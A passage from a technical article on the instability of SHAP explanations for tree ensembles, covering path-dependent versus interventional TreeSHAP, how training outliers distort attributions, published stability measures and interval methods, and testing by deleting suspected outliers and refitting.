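$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

Here v({1,2}) is the prediction, v(∅) is the average prediction, and the other two terms are expected predictions when only one feature is known. The two common versions of SHAP for trees differ in how they compute these expected predictions.

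The marginal version, also called interventional SHAP, fills in unknown features from the background data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes these SHAP values exactly for a given set of background inputs.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. In each tree, it follows the input's own branch at any cut on a known feature. At a cut on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training points that went that way. If 100 training points reached the cut and 90 went left, the left branch gets a weight of 0.9. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) uses the same formula for the path-dependent and background-data versions, but the path-dependent version uses these training ratios in place of frequencies from the background data.

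The version a user gets depends on the software. According to its documentation, the SHAP library for Python uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. The shapiq library uses the path-dependent version by default. The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random background inputs. A different random sample gives somewhat different SHAP values, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) advises users to treat a single run as one draw from a distribution.

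Users also need to check the units, because the SHAP library by default explains an XGBoost classifier's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of its probability p. A rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.998 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 does. A spike that barely changes the probability can therefore produce large SHAP values.

### When the order of the cuts matters

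If the features are independent, the two versions agree, apart from sampling error. Sarpong and Commey point out that the versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* illustrates the difference with two trees that compute the same function.

In this example, both features run from −1 to 1. The prediction is 2.03 in the bottom half of the square, where x₂ is below 0, and in the top half it is 1 on the left and 2 on the right. Two trees make these predictions. One splits on x₂ first and then splits the top half on x₁, while the other splits on x₁ first and then splits both sides on x₂. The features are correlated, with 33% of the data in the bottom left quarter, 1% in the bottom right, 27% in the top left and 39% in the top right. For an input in the top left quarter, the SHAP values are as follows.

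| Version | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that cuts on x₂ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that cuts on x₁ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

Apart from rounding, each pair adds up to −0.74, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 1.74. The path-dependent version ranks the two features in opposite orders for the two trees, which affects the 27% of the data in that quarter.

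This happens because the trees make their cuts in different orders. Suppose only x₂ is known. In the tree that cuts on x₂ first, the path-dependent method goes to the top half and averages over the training points there, which gives 1.59. In the other tree, it reaches the cut on x₁ first and weights the two sides by their shares of all the training points, which gives 1.40. The method therefore accounts for the correlation only when the tree tests the known feature first, and more training data would not fix this.

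Small details of the data can change which tree the algorithm grows. In this example, the two candidate first cuts are almost equally good, leaving mean squared errors of 0.160 and 0.158. An outlier changes the gains of the cuts, so it can change which one comes first and therefore change path-dependent SHAP values, even for inputs whose predictions stay the same. Interventional SHAP avoids this problem because it uses only the model's predictions. A forest averages over trees with different orders of cuts, which should reduce the problem for path-dependent values too.

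### Different explanations within one leaf

The paper also proves that, for a single tree, both versions give SHAP values that are constant within each cell of the grid formed by extending every threshold in the tree across the whole input space. A leaf can contain several of these cells, and SHAP values can jump between them even though the prediction does not change.

This happens in the tree that cuts on x₂ first. The bottom half is a single leaf, but the threshold at x₁ = 0, which the tree uses only in the top half, divides that leaf into two grid cells. Both versions of SHAP give the same values here.

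| Input in the bottom half | Prediction | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ just below 0 | 2.03 | −0.20 | 0.48 |
| x₁ just above 0 | 2.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The attribution of x₁ changes sign, although the tree never tests x₁ for either input, because SHAP values also depend on what the model would predict if x₂ were unknown. The input could then be in the top half, where x₁ affects the prediction.

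The boosting library CatBoost avoids such differences within a leaf because it uses the same feature and threshold for every cut at a given depth, so each leaf of a tree is a single grid cell. In other tree ensembles, a cut that isolates an outlier in one part of the input space can make explanations change abruptly in another part.

The size of a jump in SHAP values does not depend on how far the input is from the threshold. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) show this in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* with a function that equals 2x₂² when x₁ is above 0 and −x₂² otherwise. If both features follow independent standard normal distributions and x₂ = 2, the SHAP value of x₁ is 3.75 for every positive x₁ and −3.75 for every negative one. They expected x₁ to matter less further from the threshold, and they attribute the result to the global background data. They propose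 using nearby background inputs or averaging the SHAP values of neighbouring inputs.

*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) also reports that small, realistic changes to an input can cause large shifts in SHAP attributions.

### How a spike spreads across two features

Suppose an outlier adds a spike of height Δ to the response, but only inside a box where x₁ lies in one range and x₂ in another. The SHAP values of a sum of functions are the sums of their SHAP values, so we can compute the spike's contribution separately from the rest of the model.

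Let a be the share of background inputs with x₁ in the box's range, and b the share with x₂ in its range. If the features are independent, a share ab of the background inputs lies inside the box. For an input inside the box, the spike's expected predictions are

$$v(\varnothing)=ab\Delta,\qquad v(\{1\})=b\Delta,\qquad v(\{2\})=a\Delta,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=\Delta.$$

For example, if only x₁ is known, the spike contributes Δ when x₂ also falls in its range, which happens with probability b. Substituting these terms into the formula for two features gives

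$$\phi_1=\frac{\Delta(1-a)(1+b)}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{\Delta(1-b)(1+a)}{2}.$$

With a = b = 0.1 and Δ = 15.6, the height of the spike in the bootstrap forest, each feature gets a SHAP value of 7.7 inside the spike, even if x₂ has no bearing on the target. If the real relationship is y = x₁, with x₁ spread evenly from 1 to 10, a model that had learned it would always give x₂ a SHAP value of 0 and would never give x₁ more than 4.5.

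The attribution to x₂ is still faithful to the model. Moving x₂ out of its range lowers the prediction by 15.6, just as moving x₁ does. Lundberg and colleagues count equal credit as an advantage of SHAP when an output depends on several conditions being true at once. They contrast SHAP with the older Saabas method, which considers features only in the order the tree cuts on them. If the tree finished its cuts on x₁ before starting on x₂, the Saabas method would give x₁ 1.4 and x₂ 14.0, although both features have the same role in the spike.

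Changing the background data makes little difference inside the box. For any shares a and b up to 0.1, each feature's Shapley value is between 7.0 and 8.6. Correlation between the features also matters little for interventional SHAP, since it changes only v(∅). With a = b = 0.1, each feature's value is between 7.0 and 7.8 whatever the correlation.

The shape of the box matters more. If its x₁ range covers 1% of the background inputs and its x₂ range covers 50%, x₁ gets 11.6 and x₂ gets 3.9. If the trees isolate the outlier without splitting on x₂, x₂ gets nothing from the spike.

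With more features, each gets a smaller part of the spike, but the irrelevant ones can get more in total. If the box has the same share a in each of d independent features, each feature gets

$$\frac{\Delta(1-a^d)}{d}.$$

With four features, each gets 3.9. If only one of them affects the target, the other three together get 11.7 of the 15.6. This assumes every tree isolates the outlier in the same box. In a real forest, the boxes differ between trees, and the SHAP values are averages over the trees.

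### Inputs outside the box

An input outside the box does not get the spike's prediction, but its SHAP values can still change. Suppose x₁ is in the box's range and x₂ is not. Then v({1}) is still bΔ, because x₂ could have been in range, and the same formula gives

$$\phi_1=\frac{\Delta b(1-a)}{2},\qquad \phi_2=-\frac{\Delta b(1+a)}{2}.$$

If both features are out of range, each gets −abΔ/2. With the same numbers as before, the spike contributes the following amounts.

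| Input | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both features in range | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Only x₁ in range | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Neither in range | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Outside the box, the effect depends on the background shares. It is small if the box is small in both directions, but it can be large if the box is a long strip. With shares of 1% in x₁ and 50% in x₂, an input with only x₁ in range gets 3.9 for x₁ and −3.9 for x₂. These attributions almost cancel, and the outlier doesn't affect the prediction there. But the user sees two strong, opposite influences that come entirely from the outlier.

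*The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same mechanism deliberately. It builds models in which it is obvious which features influence a prediction, then chooses values elsewhere in the input space to make the SHAP scores misleading. In one example, three chosen leaf values give two features scores of 0 and two others nonzero scores. An outlier in the training data usually changes fewer leaf values, and those changes are not chosen to mislead.

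Tree size also affects how far the outlier's influence on explanations spreads. In the earlier ten-by-ten grid with an outlier at (6, 6), deep boosted trees kept the error almost entirely in one square, while stumps spread it along a row and a column. With the 100 grid points as background data, the outlier changes the SHAP values by these amounts.

| Input | Deep trees, x₁ | Deep trees, x₂ | Stumps, x₁ | Stumps, x₂ |
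|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 11.9 | 11.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| (6, 1) | 1.1 | −1.3 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Stumps reduce the distortion at the outlier by more than four-fifths. At (6, 1), they double the distortion for x₁ but nearly remove it for x₂. A sum of stumps has no interactions between features, so the SHAP value of x₂ depends only on x₂ and does not jump when x₁ crosses a threshold. Stumps may be a poor choice if the target depends on interactions, because they cannot capture them.

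### How far a few more training points could move SHAP values

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how much SHAP values could change if a few more points fell into the leaves of an existing tree. They start by showing that, for a fixed tree and input, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell}c_{i\ell}\,w_\ell.$$

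w_ℓ is the value of leaf ℓ. The coefficient c_iℓ depends on how much more often mixtures of the input and the background data reach that leaf when feature i is known. It does not depend on the leaf values. For the box with a = b = 0.1, the coefficient of the leaf inside the box is 0.495 for both features, so raising that leaf's value by 1 raises both SHAP values by 0.495.

Zhu and colleagues study classification with two classes. If n of the N training points in a leaf belong to the target class, the leaf value is n/N. Adding m points whose class is unknown gives a range of possible values,

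$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

The width of this range is m/(N + m), so the uncertainty is greatest for small leaves. With one added point, the width is 0.5 for a leaf that holds a single training point, 0.17 for one with five points and 0.016 for one with 60.

The user chooses the total number of added points, s, but not where they fall. For the "pessimistic" interval, the method places the points where they would lower the SHAP value most, then where they would raise it most. It adds them one at a time, each to the leaf where it has the greatest effect. This gives the exact worst case for a single tree, because each extra point in the same leaf has less effect than the one before. A second, "averaging" interval assumes that the points fall into leaves at random and is never wider than the pessimistic one.

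A single tree that predicts diabetes from eight features illustrates the method. For a 21-year-old patient whom the tree classifies as not diabetic, the two strongest features are blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). The table gives the sizes of the SHAP values with s = 2, all of which count against diabetes.

| Feature | SHAP value | Pessimistic interval | Averaging interval |
|---|---|---|---|
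| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.135 to 0.138 |
| BMI | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.128 to 0.131 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.057 to 0.060 |

The pessimistic intervals for glucose and BMI overlap, but both are clearly above age. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend telling the user that glucose and BMI are the two main factors, without ranking one above the other. For a second patient, whom the tree classifies as diabetic, glucose is clearly first, at 0.357 against 0.108 for the next feature.

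Overlapping intervals do not prove that the order of two features could change, because glucose might reach its lowest value with one placement of the added points and BMI its highest with another. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest computing an interval for the difference between the two SHAP values instead, but they leave a detailed study of rankings to future work.

### Do the intervals match real retraining?

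Zhu and colleagues also compared the pessimistic intervals with how much SHAP values actually changed after retraining. On each of four datasets, they retrained single trees and forests of 100 trees on 100 bootstrap samples. For each test input, they recorded the range of each feature's SHAP value across the retrained models. They measured the rank correlation between these ranges and the interval widths. For the forests, they also measured how the average interval width related to the model's certainty, meaning the gap between the two class probabilities.

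| Dataset | Width and retraining range, single tree | Width and retraining range, forest | Width and certainty, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.74 |
| Breast cancer | 0.36 | 0.92 | −0.46 |
| Ionosphere | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.65 |
| Mortality | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.72 |

The intervals are a good guide to which features' SHAP values vary most in a forest, and computing them doesn't require retraining the forest 100 times. They are less reliable for single trees, probably because retraining often changes a tree's cuts, while the method keeps them fixed. Averaging over many trees evens out some of these changes.

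The correlations may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they compare features within each input, and a feature the model hardly uses will have both a narrow interval and a narrow range after retraining. Datasets with 30 or more features may have many of these. A rank correlation also does not measure whether the intervals are wide enough to contain the retrained values.

The negative correlations in the last column mean that the intervals are wider near the decision boundary, where the two classes are almost equally likely. Smaller leaves probably explain this. For a given placement of the added points, the width of a SHAP interval depends on the coefficients and the number of training points in each leaf, but not on the leaf values. Trees keep splitting where the classes are mixed, so the leaves there tend to be small. A mislabelled point surrounded by points of the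 other class also creates a mixed region, so it could widen the intervals even far from the real boundary.

In another experiment, they used the intervals to reduce the importance of irrelevant features. They simulated 2,000 points with 50 features, five of which affected the target, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. A relevant feature ranked above an irrelevant one 82% of the time. Using the value closest to zero in each pessimistic interval raised this to 83%. A competing method, which uses the points left out of each tree's bootstrap sample, reached 85%. The gain from the intervals is small and based on only five repetitions.

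### What the intervals miss near an outlier

The method keeps every cut fixed, but a new outlier can change the cuts as well as the leaf values. The comparison by Brophy and colleagues suggests this matters a lot in boosted models.

Zhu and colleagues also required at least 5, 10 or 20 training points in each leaf, whichever worked best, so their trees could not give an outlier its own leaf the way fully grown trees do. In the box example, where the leaf's coefficient is 0.495, one added point could lower a feature's SHAP value by 0.25 if the leaf held a single point of the target class, but by only 0.08 if it held five.

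For forests, the intervals can be wider than necessary because the method picks the leaf with the largest effect in each tree separately, even though there may be no input that reaches all of those leaves. The results are therefore outer bounds on the pessimistic intervals.

The limits on each leaf value also depend on the task being classification. An added point either belongs to the target class or doesn't, so the leaf value stays between 0 and 1. A regression target has no such limits, so using similar intervals for regression would require first deciding how extreme a new target value could be.

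## Measuring instability and finding its source

The simplest way to measure an explanation's instability is to change one thing and compare the explanations before and after. That thing can be the input, the explanation method's random draws, the training run, or a single training point. Most research has started with the input.

### The largest change near an input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed an early measure of stability. Let g(x) be the list of attributions for input x. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of distance, among all inputs within a distance ε:

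$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

If moving the input by 0.1 changes the explanation by 0.2, the ratio is 2. No particular value counts as good, so the ratio is only useful for comparing methods.

They trained random forests on standard datasets and used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions for randomly chosen test inputs. For each input, they searched within a distance of 0.1 for the neighbour with the largest ratio. Explanations are slow to compute, so the search could try only 40 neighbours. In the Boston house price data, they found two almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. For datasets made up of categories, where tiny changes make little sense, they compared each input only with real test records nearby.

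They also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is not. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see everything that affects its output, including artefacts, but someone trying to learn about the world needs an explanation that leaves out unstable effects and is therefore at least as stable as the model.

### What goes wrong at a step

Pala and García-Cuesta (2024), in *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness*, object that this ratio does not work for a forest's SHAP values, which change in steps. If the explanation jumps by J at a threshold a distance s from the input, the ratio just across the threshold is J/s. This grows without limit as s shrinks, even if J is tiny, so the ratio mostly reflects how close the input is to a threshold.

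They replace the maximum with an average:

$$\bar L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal N}\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Here 𝒩 is an evenly spaced grid of points around x that have the same predicted class as x. The next table shows both measures for the SHAP values of the large bootstrap forest in the ten-point example, with ε = 0.5. That example has no classes, so 𝒩 includes every grid point around x. At x = 5.5, the SHAP value jumps by 10.4 with the outlier and by 0.6 on clean data.

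| Input | Largest ratio, with outlier | Largest ratio, clean data | Average ratio, with outlier | Average ratio, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 104 | 6 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 5.51 | 1,040 | 60 | 41 | 2.4 |
| 5.501 | 10,400 | 600 | 65 | 3.7 |

At any one input, both measures are about 17 times higher with the outlier. The maximum becomes misleading when comparing different inputs. It is 600 for a harmless step measured from 5.501, but only 104 for the edge of the spike measured from 5.6. The average ranks the two correctly, at 3.7 for the step and 17 for the spike.

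With one feature, the average still grows near a threshold, but only in proportion to ln(ε/s), and with two or more features it stays finite. If inputs are equally likely to lie anywhere within ε of a threshold, the expected value of J/s is infinite, so its mean over a test set depends mainly on the few inputs closest to a threshold. The expected value of the average version is J/(2ε) for one feature, which is proportional to the size of the jump.

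Pala and García-Cuesta add that the problem becomes more frequent as a forest gets more trees. More trees bring the nearest threshold closer, but they also make each jump smaller. If the thresholds are scattered at random, ten times as many trees make both about ten times smaller, so the typical ratio between them hardly changes.

Both measures can miss a spike. At x = 5.75 with ε = 0.2, the input is inside the spike, but all the neighbours are in the same cell, so both measures are 0. The rule about predicted classes can also hide a spike. Around a mislabelled point, it discards the neighbours whose predicted class differs from the input's, and the explanation may change most between those neighbours and the input.

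### Single trees and forests

Pala and García-Cuesta expected forests to have more stable explanations than single trees, because averaging makes the jumps smaller. They tested this on four small classification datasets, using 10,000 neighbours per input and changing each feature by at most 1% of its range. The table gives the mean of their average ratio, where lower values mean more stable explanations.

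| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest | Forest, agreeing trees only | Trees left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 12.1% |
| Glass | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 24.9% |
| Seeds | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 14.0% |
| Banknote | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.28 | 2.5% |

The results do not show that forests are more stable. The forest has a lower mean than the single tree only on Glass and Banknote, and neither difference is statistically significant. On Wine, the tree scores a perfect 0 because none of the altered inputs crossed a threshold that mattered. The tree also got two of the 18 test inputs wrong, while the forest got none wrong.

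On Seeds, the tree and the forest had similar means, but the standard deviation across inputs was 2.02 for the tree and 0.72 for the forest. The tree has fewer but larger jumps, so it probably gave most inputs very stable explanations and a few inputs very unstable ones.

The column for agreeing trees shows the results for AXOM, the proposed method. A forest's SHAP values are the averages of its trees' SHAP values. AXOM averages only over the trees that vote for the class the forest predicts, on the grounds that the other trees' values explain a different decision. This lowered the mean by 15% to 27%, and the difference from the ordinary forest was significant on all four datasets.

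The resulting values no longer add up to the forest's output. Suppose 60% of the trees vote for a class that gets 50% of the votes on average over the background data. The forest's SHAP values add up to 0.1, but those of the agreeing trees add up to about 0.5, as if every tree had voted for that class.

AXOM can also increase the influence of a mislabelled point. In the earlier example, the wrong label wins with about 71% of the vote. AXOM then drops most of the trees trained without the point, so the share trained on the wrong label rises from 63% to 90%. Pala and García-Cuesta acknowledge that their reasoning holds only when the forest's prediction is correct.

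### Forests, boosting and other models

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared random forests with XGBoost on four cybersecurity datasets. They changed the inputs by up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature and recorded D(ε), the average change in the SHAP values for changes of size ε. Their stability index is

$$1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{D(\varepsilon)}{D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon.$$

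The index is 0.5 if the SHAP values change steadily as ε grows, and close to 0 if they reach their full change almost at once. The last column below comes from a separate check with five random seeds.

| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | Seeds with the forest ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 4 of 5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 5 of 5 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | 3 of 5 |
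| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 4 of 5 |

The forest scores higher than XGBoost on every dataset, though its lead on NF-ToN-IoT is within the variation between seeds. When Rajhans and Khawarev chose the input changes differently, the forest still scored higher on the first two datasets, the models tied on NF-ToN-IoT, and XGBoost scored higher on HIKARI-2021.

The index measures how soon the explanations change but not by how much, so two models can have the same score even if one model's SHAP values change a hundred times as much. Rajhans and Khawarev dismiss the reversed result on HIKARI-2021 as an artefact of this scaling, because XGBoost's SHAP values changed about ten times as much as the forest's. But XGBoost's values were in log-odds and the forest's were in probabilities. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, and by much less when the model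 is confident. The units alone could therefore explain most or all of the tenfold difference.

In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) seem to agree that forests do well, but they use "robust" for a different property. They trained four classifiers to predict whether drilling at a site would find oil or gas, then measured each feature's necessity, which is how often changing that feature alone changes the predicted class. They call an explanation robust if the features it ranks higher are also more necessary.

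The forest did best of the four with LIME, and the forest and logistic regression did best with SHAP. This suggests that the explanations ranked the forest's features sensibly. It doesn't show whether two similar sites would get similar explanations, so it neither supports nor contradicts the results for XGBoost.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, measured stability under small changes using the average rank correlation between an input's explanation and those of its neighbours. They compared nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests of 25 trees and neural networks. Each type of model had its own explanation method. The neural networks used DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference input back through the network. They also tried SHAP on these networks. The table gives the correlations as percentages.

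| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Neural network, DeepLIFT | Neural network, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61 | 89 | 85 | 14 |
| Bank | 52 | 74 | 79 | 10 |
| HELOC | 71 | 81 | 84 | 9 |
| Cancer | 83 | 81 | 98 | 17 |
| White wine | 70 | 67 | 93 | 36 |

The forest has the highest score only on Adult, and the lowest of the three models on Cancer and White wine if the networks are explained with DeepLIFT. Changing the explanation method on the same network changes its score by 57 to 81 points, while the three models with their own methods differ by only 13 to 28. The table therefore cannot show which type of model is more stable.

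These results conflict less than they appear to, because each study measures something different. There is moderate evidence that forests are more stable than boosted ensembles, but little evidence on whether forests are more or less stable than neural networks. A fair comparison would use the same explanation method, units and neighbours for every model.

### Noise from the explanation method

An explanation can also change when the input and the model stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures this by using separate random seeds for training and for choosing the background data. Changing only the background seed shows how much instability comes from the explanation method, and changing only the training seed shows how much comes from training. The experiments used five runs per setting, 100 background inputs, and versions of SHAP that estimate the values from a sample of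 feature combinations.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explanation method on the two small datasets (392 and 988 records). The explanation method caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 records each). More data probably makes the trained models more alike, but it does not reduce the error from drawing only 100 background inputs.

The amount of disagreement depended heavily on how it was measured. On a large credit dataset, the distance between two lists of attributions almost never exceeded the paper's reference level for random variation, but the top three features changed by more than their own reference level in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. Both results can hold because small changes can reorder features with similar attributions. For example, a change of 0.002 can swap two features with attributions of 0.101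 and 0.100. A lender that reports only the three main reasons for a refusal could then give a different list.

Explanations that are consistent between runs can also be far from the one computed with the full background data. Summarising the background data as a few cluster centres greatly reduced the variation between runs, but for a decision tree on the credit data, 89% of these explanations differed from the full-background one by more than the reference level for the top three features, compared with 6% for random background samples.

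Users of tree ensembles can avoid most of this noise by reusing one saved background set. Because TreeSHAP is exact, an unchanged model will then give the same SHAP values for the same input. Any remaining difference between two runs must come from the model.

### Noise from retraining

Correlated features are a common reason SHAP values change after retraining. Suppose the ten-point data had a second column that was an exact copy of x. A model that cut only on the first column would make the same predictions as one that cut only on the second. At x = 5.6, each model would assign the full SHAP value of 13.5 to the column it cut on and 0 to the other.

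Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that boosting makes this worse. If the first tree happens to split on one of two correlated features, it removes part of that feature's signal from the residuals. The remaining signal still fits the chosen feature slightly better than the other, so later trees tend to choose it again. In their simulations, importance within a group of correlated features became more concentrated as a single model gained trees, but not when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

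Stability here is the average rank correlation between the feature rankings from 50 repeated runs, each on new simulated data. For the usual procedure of tuning XGBoost and keeping the best model, stability fell from 0.972 when features were uncorrelated to 0.952 when their correlation was 0.95. The effect was much larger on a real breast cancer dataset, where many features measure nearly the same thing. Stability there was only 0.376, even though every run used the same data.

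They also separated the effects of the data and the training run by combining seven simulated datasets with seven training seeds at a correlation of 0.9. The data accounted for 38% of the variation in importance, the training seed for 41%, and their interaction and other noise for the remaining 22%. The seed also affected the choice of settings such as tree depth, so its share includes more than the effect of random sampling within a fixed procedure. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models cut the variation due to the seed by 86%.

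These figures all describe global rankings, which average absolute SHAP values over many inputs. The explanation of a single prediction is not averaged this way, so it may vary more.

In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) measured how often a classifier's predicted cause of death changed when they refitted it after deleting one training record or taking a bootstrap sample. Their main dataset had 6,115 training records in five cause-of-death categories. They compared a single decision tree with an average of 500 trees, each trained on a random half of the data.

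| Change to the training data | Changed predictions, single tree | Changed predictions, 500 trees |
|---|---|---|
| One record deleted | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Bootstrap sample | 31.7% | 12.5% |

Averaging greatly reduced instability when the data changed substantially, but slightly increased it when only one record was missing. Edelhertz and colleagues attribute the increase to noise from the random choice of samples. They link the benefit to the training points having more equal influence, because each highly influential point is missing from some of the samples. This is also why the outlier has less weight in the ten-point forest than in a single tree.

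### Deleting the suspected outlier

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an outlier on an explanation. The stability tests change only the input, the SHAP experiment changes random seeds, and Caraker and colleagues change whole datasets or training runs. Edelhertz and colleagues come closest because they deleted records one at a time, but they measured predictions, not explanations. They also chose the 500 records to delete at random from 6,115, so any particular outlier had about an 8% chance of being among them.

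A direct test is to delete the suspected point, refit the model and explain the same input again. If g_s(x) is the explanation from the model trained with seed s, and the superscript (−i) means that training point i is missing, the average change over S seeds is

$$E_i(x)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl\|g_s(x)-g_s^{(-i)}(x)\bigr\|.$$

Repeating the calculation for ordinary points near the input shows how much change to expect from deleting any one point. All other settings, including the background data, should stay the same. Removing the outlier from the background data would change the SHAP values even if the model stayed the same.

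The following table applies the test to the large bootstrap forest at x = 5.6, with the original ten inputs as background data.

| Deleted point | Prediction at x = 5.6 | SHAP value at x = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 13.5 |
| x = 4 | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| x = 5 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| x = 6 (the outlier) | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| x = 7 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

Deleting the outlier changes the SHAP value by about 13.5, while deleting any other point changes it by at most 1.0. The outlier's position does not explain the difference, because if its target at x = 6 had been 6, deleting it would have changed the SHAP value by only 0.3.

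The same test can measure how much of an explanation's instability comes from the outlier. Moving the input from 5.6 to 5.4 lowers the SHAP value by 10.4 in the original forest, but by only 0.6 in the forest without the outlier. So nearly all the instability here comes from the outlier, and the rest comes from the forest's ordinary steps.

The seeds have to match because random differences between forests can be larger than the effect of deleting an ordinary point. Two forests of 500 trees with different seeds typically differ by about 0.7 in their prediction at x = 5.6, while deleting the point at x = 5 changes the prediction by only 0.4. The outlier's effect would be obvious even with different seeds, but a smaller effect could be hidden by this noise.

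Using the same seed is not enough, because removing a row may change which rows the random generator selects for every tree. Keeping the row but setting its weight to zero solves this, provided the software treats a zero weight as a deletion.

For a forest, it is even simpler to average only the trees whose bootstrap samples did not contain the deleted point. Edelhertz and colleagues avoided some refitting by reusing models whose samples lacked that point. In a bootstrap forest, a given point is missing from the samples of about 37% of the trees, or roughly 184 out of 500, and averaging those trees is almost the same as refitting without the point. In the ten-point example, this gives a prediction of 5.4 at x = 5.6, compared with 5.5 after a real refit. The explanation of this smaller forest can then replace g_s^(−i).

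Boosted models need to be refit, because each tree depends on the earlier ones. Influence experiments by Brophy and colleagues showed that deleting even an ordinary point can move the cuts, so the comparison with ordinary points matters more for these models.

Deleting one point at a time can miss outliers that occur together. Suppose a large dataset contains two copies of the same typing error. About 86% of the trees have at least one copy in-bag, and deleting one lowers this only to 63%. The spike therefore shrinks by about a quarter, although deleting both copies would remove it.

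A large effect also does not prove that the point is wrong. A correct record of a rare event would give the same result, so someone still has to check the record.

### Finding points to delete

Refitting the model once for every training point is usually too slow, so users need a shorter list of candidates. For a regression forest, the weights aᵢ(x) already show which training points contribute most to a prediction. A point with a high weight and a target far from its neighbours' targets, like the outlier in the ten-point example, is an obvious candidate.

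*TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) presents a method for binary classifiers, including boosted ones. The method represents each data point by the leaves it reaches and their values. The similarity between two points is the sum of the squared values of the leaves they share. For example, suppose an input reaches leaves with values 5 and 3.8 in a two-tree model. Its similarity to a training point that reaches both leaves is 5² + 3.8² = 39.44, and its similarity to one that shares only the first leaf is 25.

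TREX then trains a simpler model, such as a support vector machine, to imitate the ensemble using these similarities. The score of this model is a sum over the training points, and the contribution of point i to the prediction for x is

$$\alpha_i\,\hat y_i\,k(x_i,x),$$

where k is the similarity, ŷᵢ is the class the ensemble predicts for point i (+1 or −1), and αᵢ is a weight that the simpler model learns. The points with the largest contributions are the candidates. Brophy and Lowd report that on four datasets TREX found noisy training points better than the previous best method, and ran orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives.

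The formula uses the class that the ensemble predicts for the training point, not its recorded label. If the ensemble predicts the wrong label recorded for a mislabelled point, that point counts towards the wrong class, and TREX can find it among the main contributors to a wrong prediction nearby. The point counts towards the right class if the ensemble predicts that class despite the label.

A candidate chosen for its influence is better compared with the most influential points for other inputs whose predictions look normal than with randomly chosen points. Even in clean data, the most influential of 1,000 points will usually have a larger effect than a randomly chosen one.

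Methods of this kind rank training points by their effect on a prediction, so they can miss outliers that affect only its explanation. In the earlier example of a strip-shaped spike, the outlier changed the SHAP values of an input outside the strip but not its prediction, so a list based on that prediction could omit the outlier. If the list also includes the training points with the largest out-of-bag errors, the test may detect the outlier.

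## What an unstable explanation can be trusted for

Deleting a suspected outlier and refitting the model can show why an explanation is unstable. The user still has to decide what to do with the explanation, and researchers disagree about what its instability means.

### Defect or accurate report

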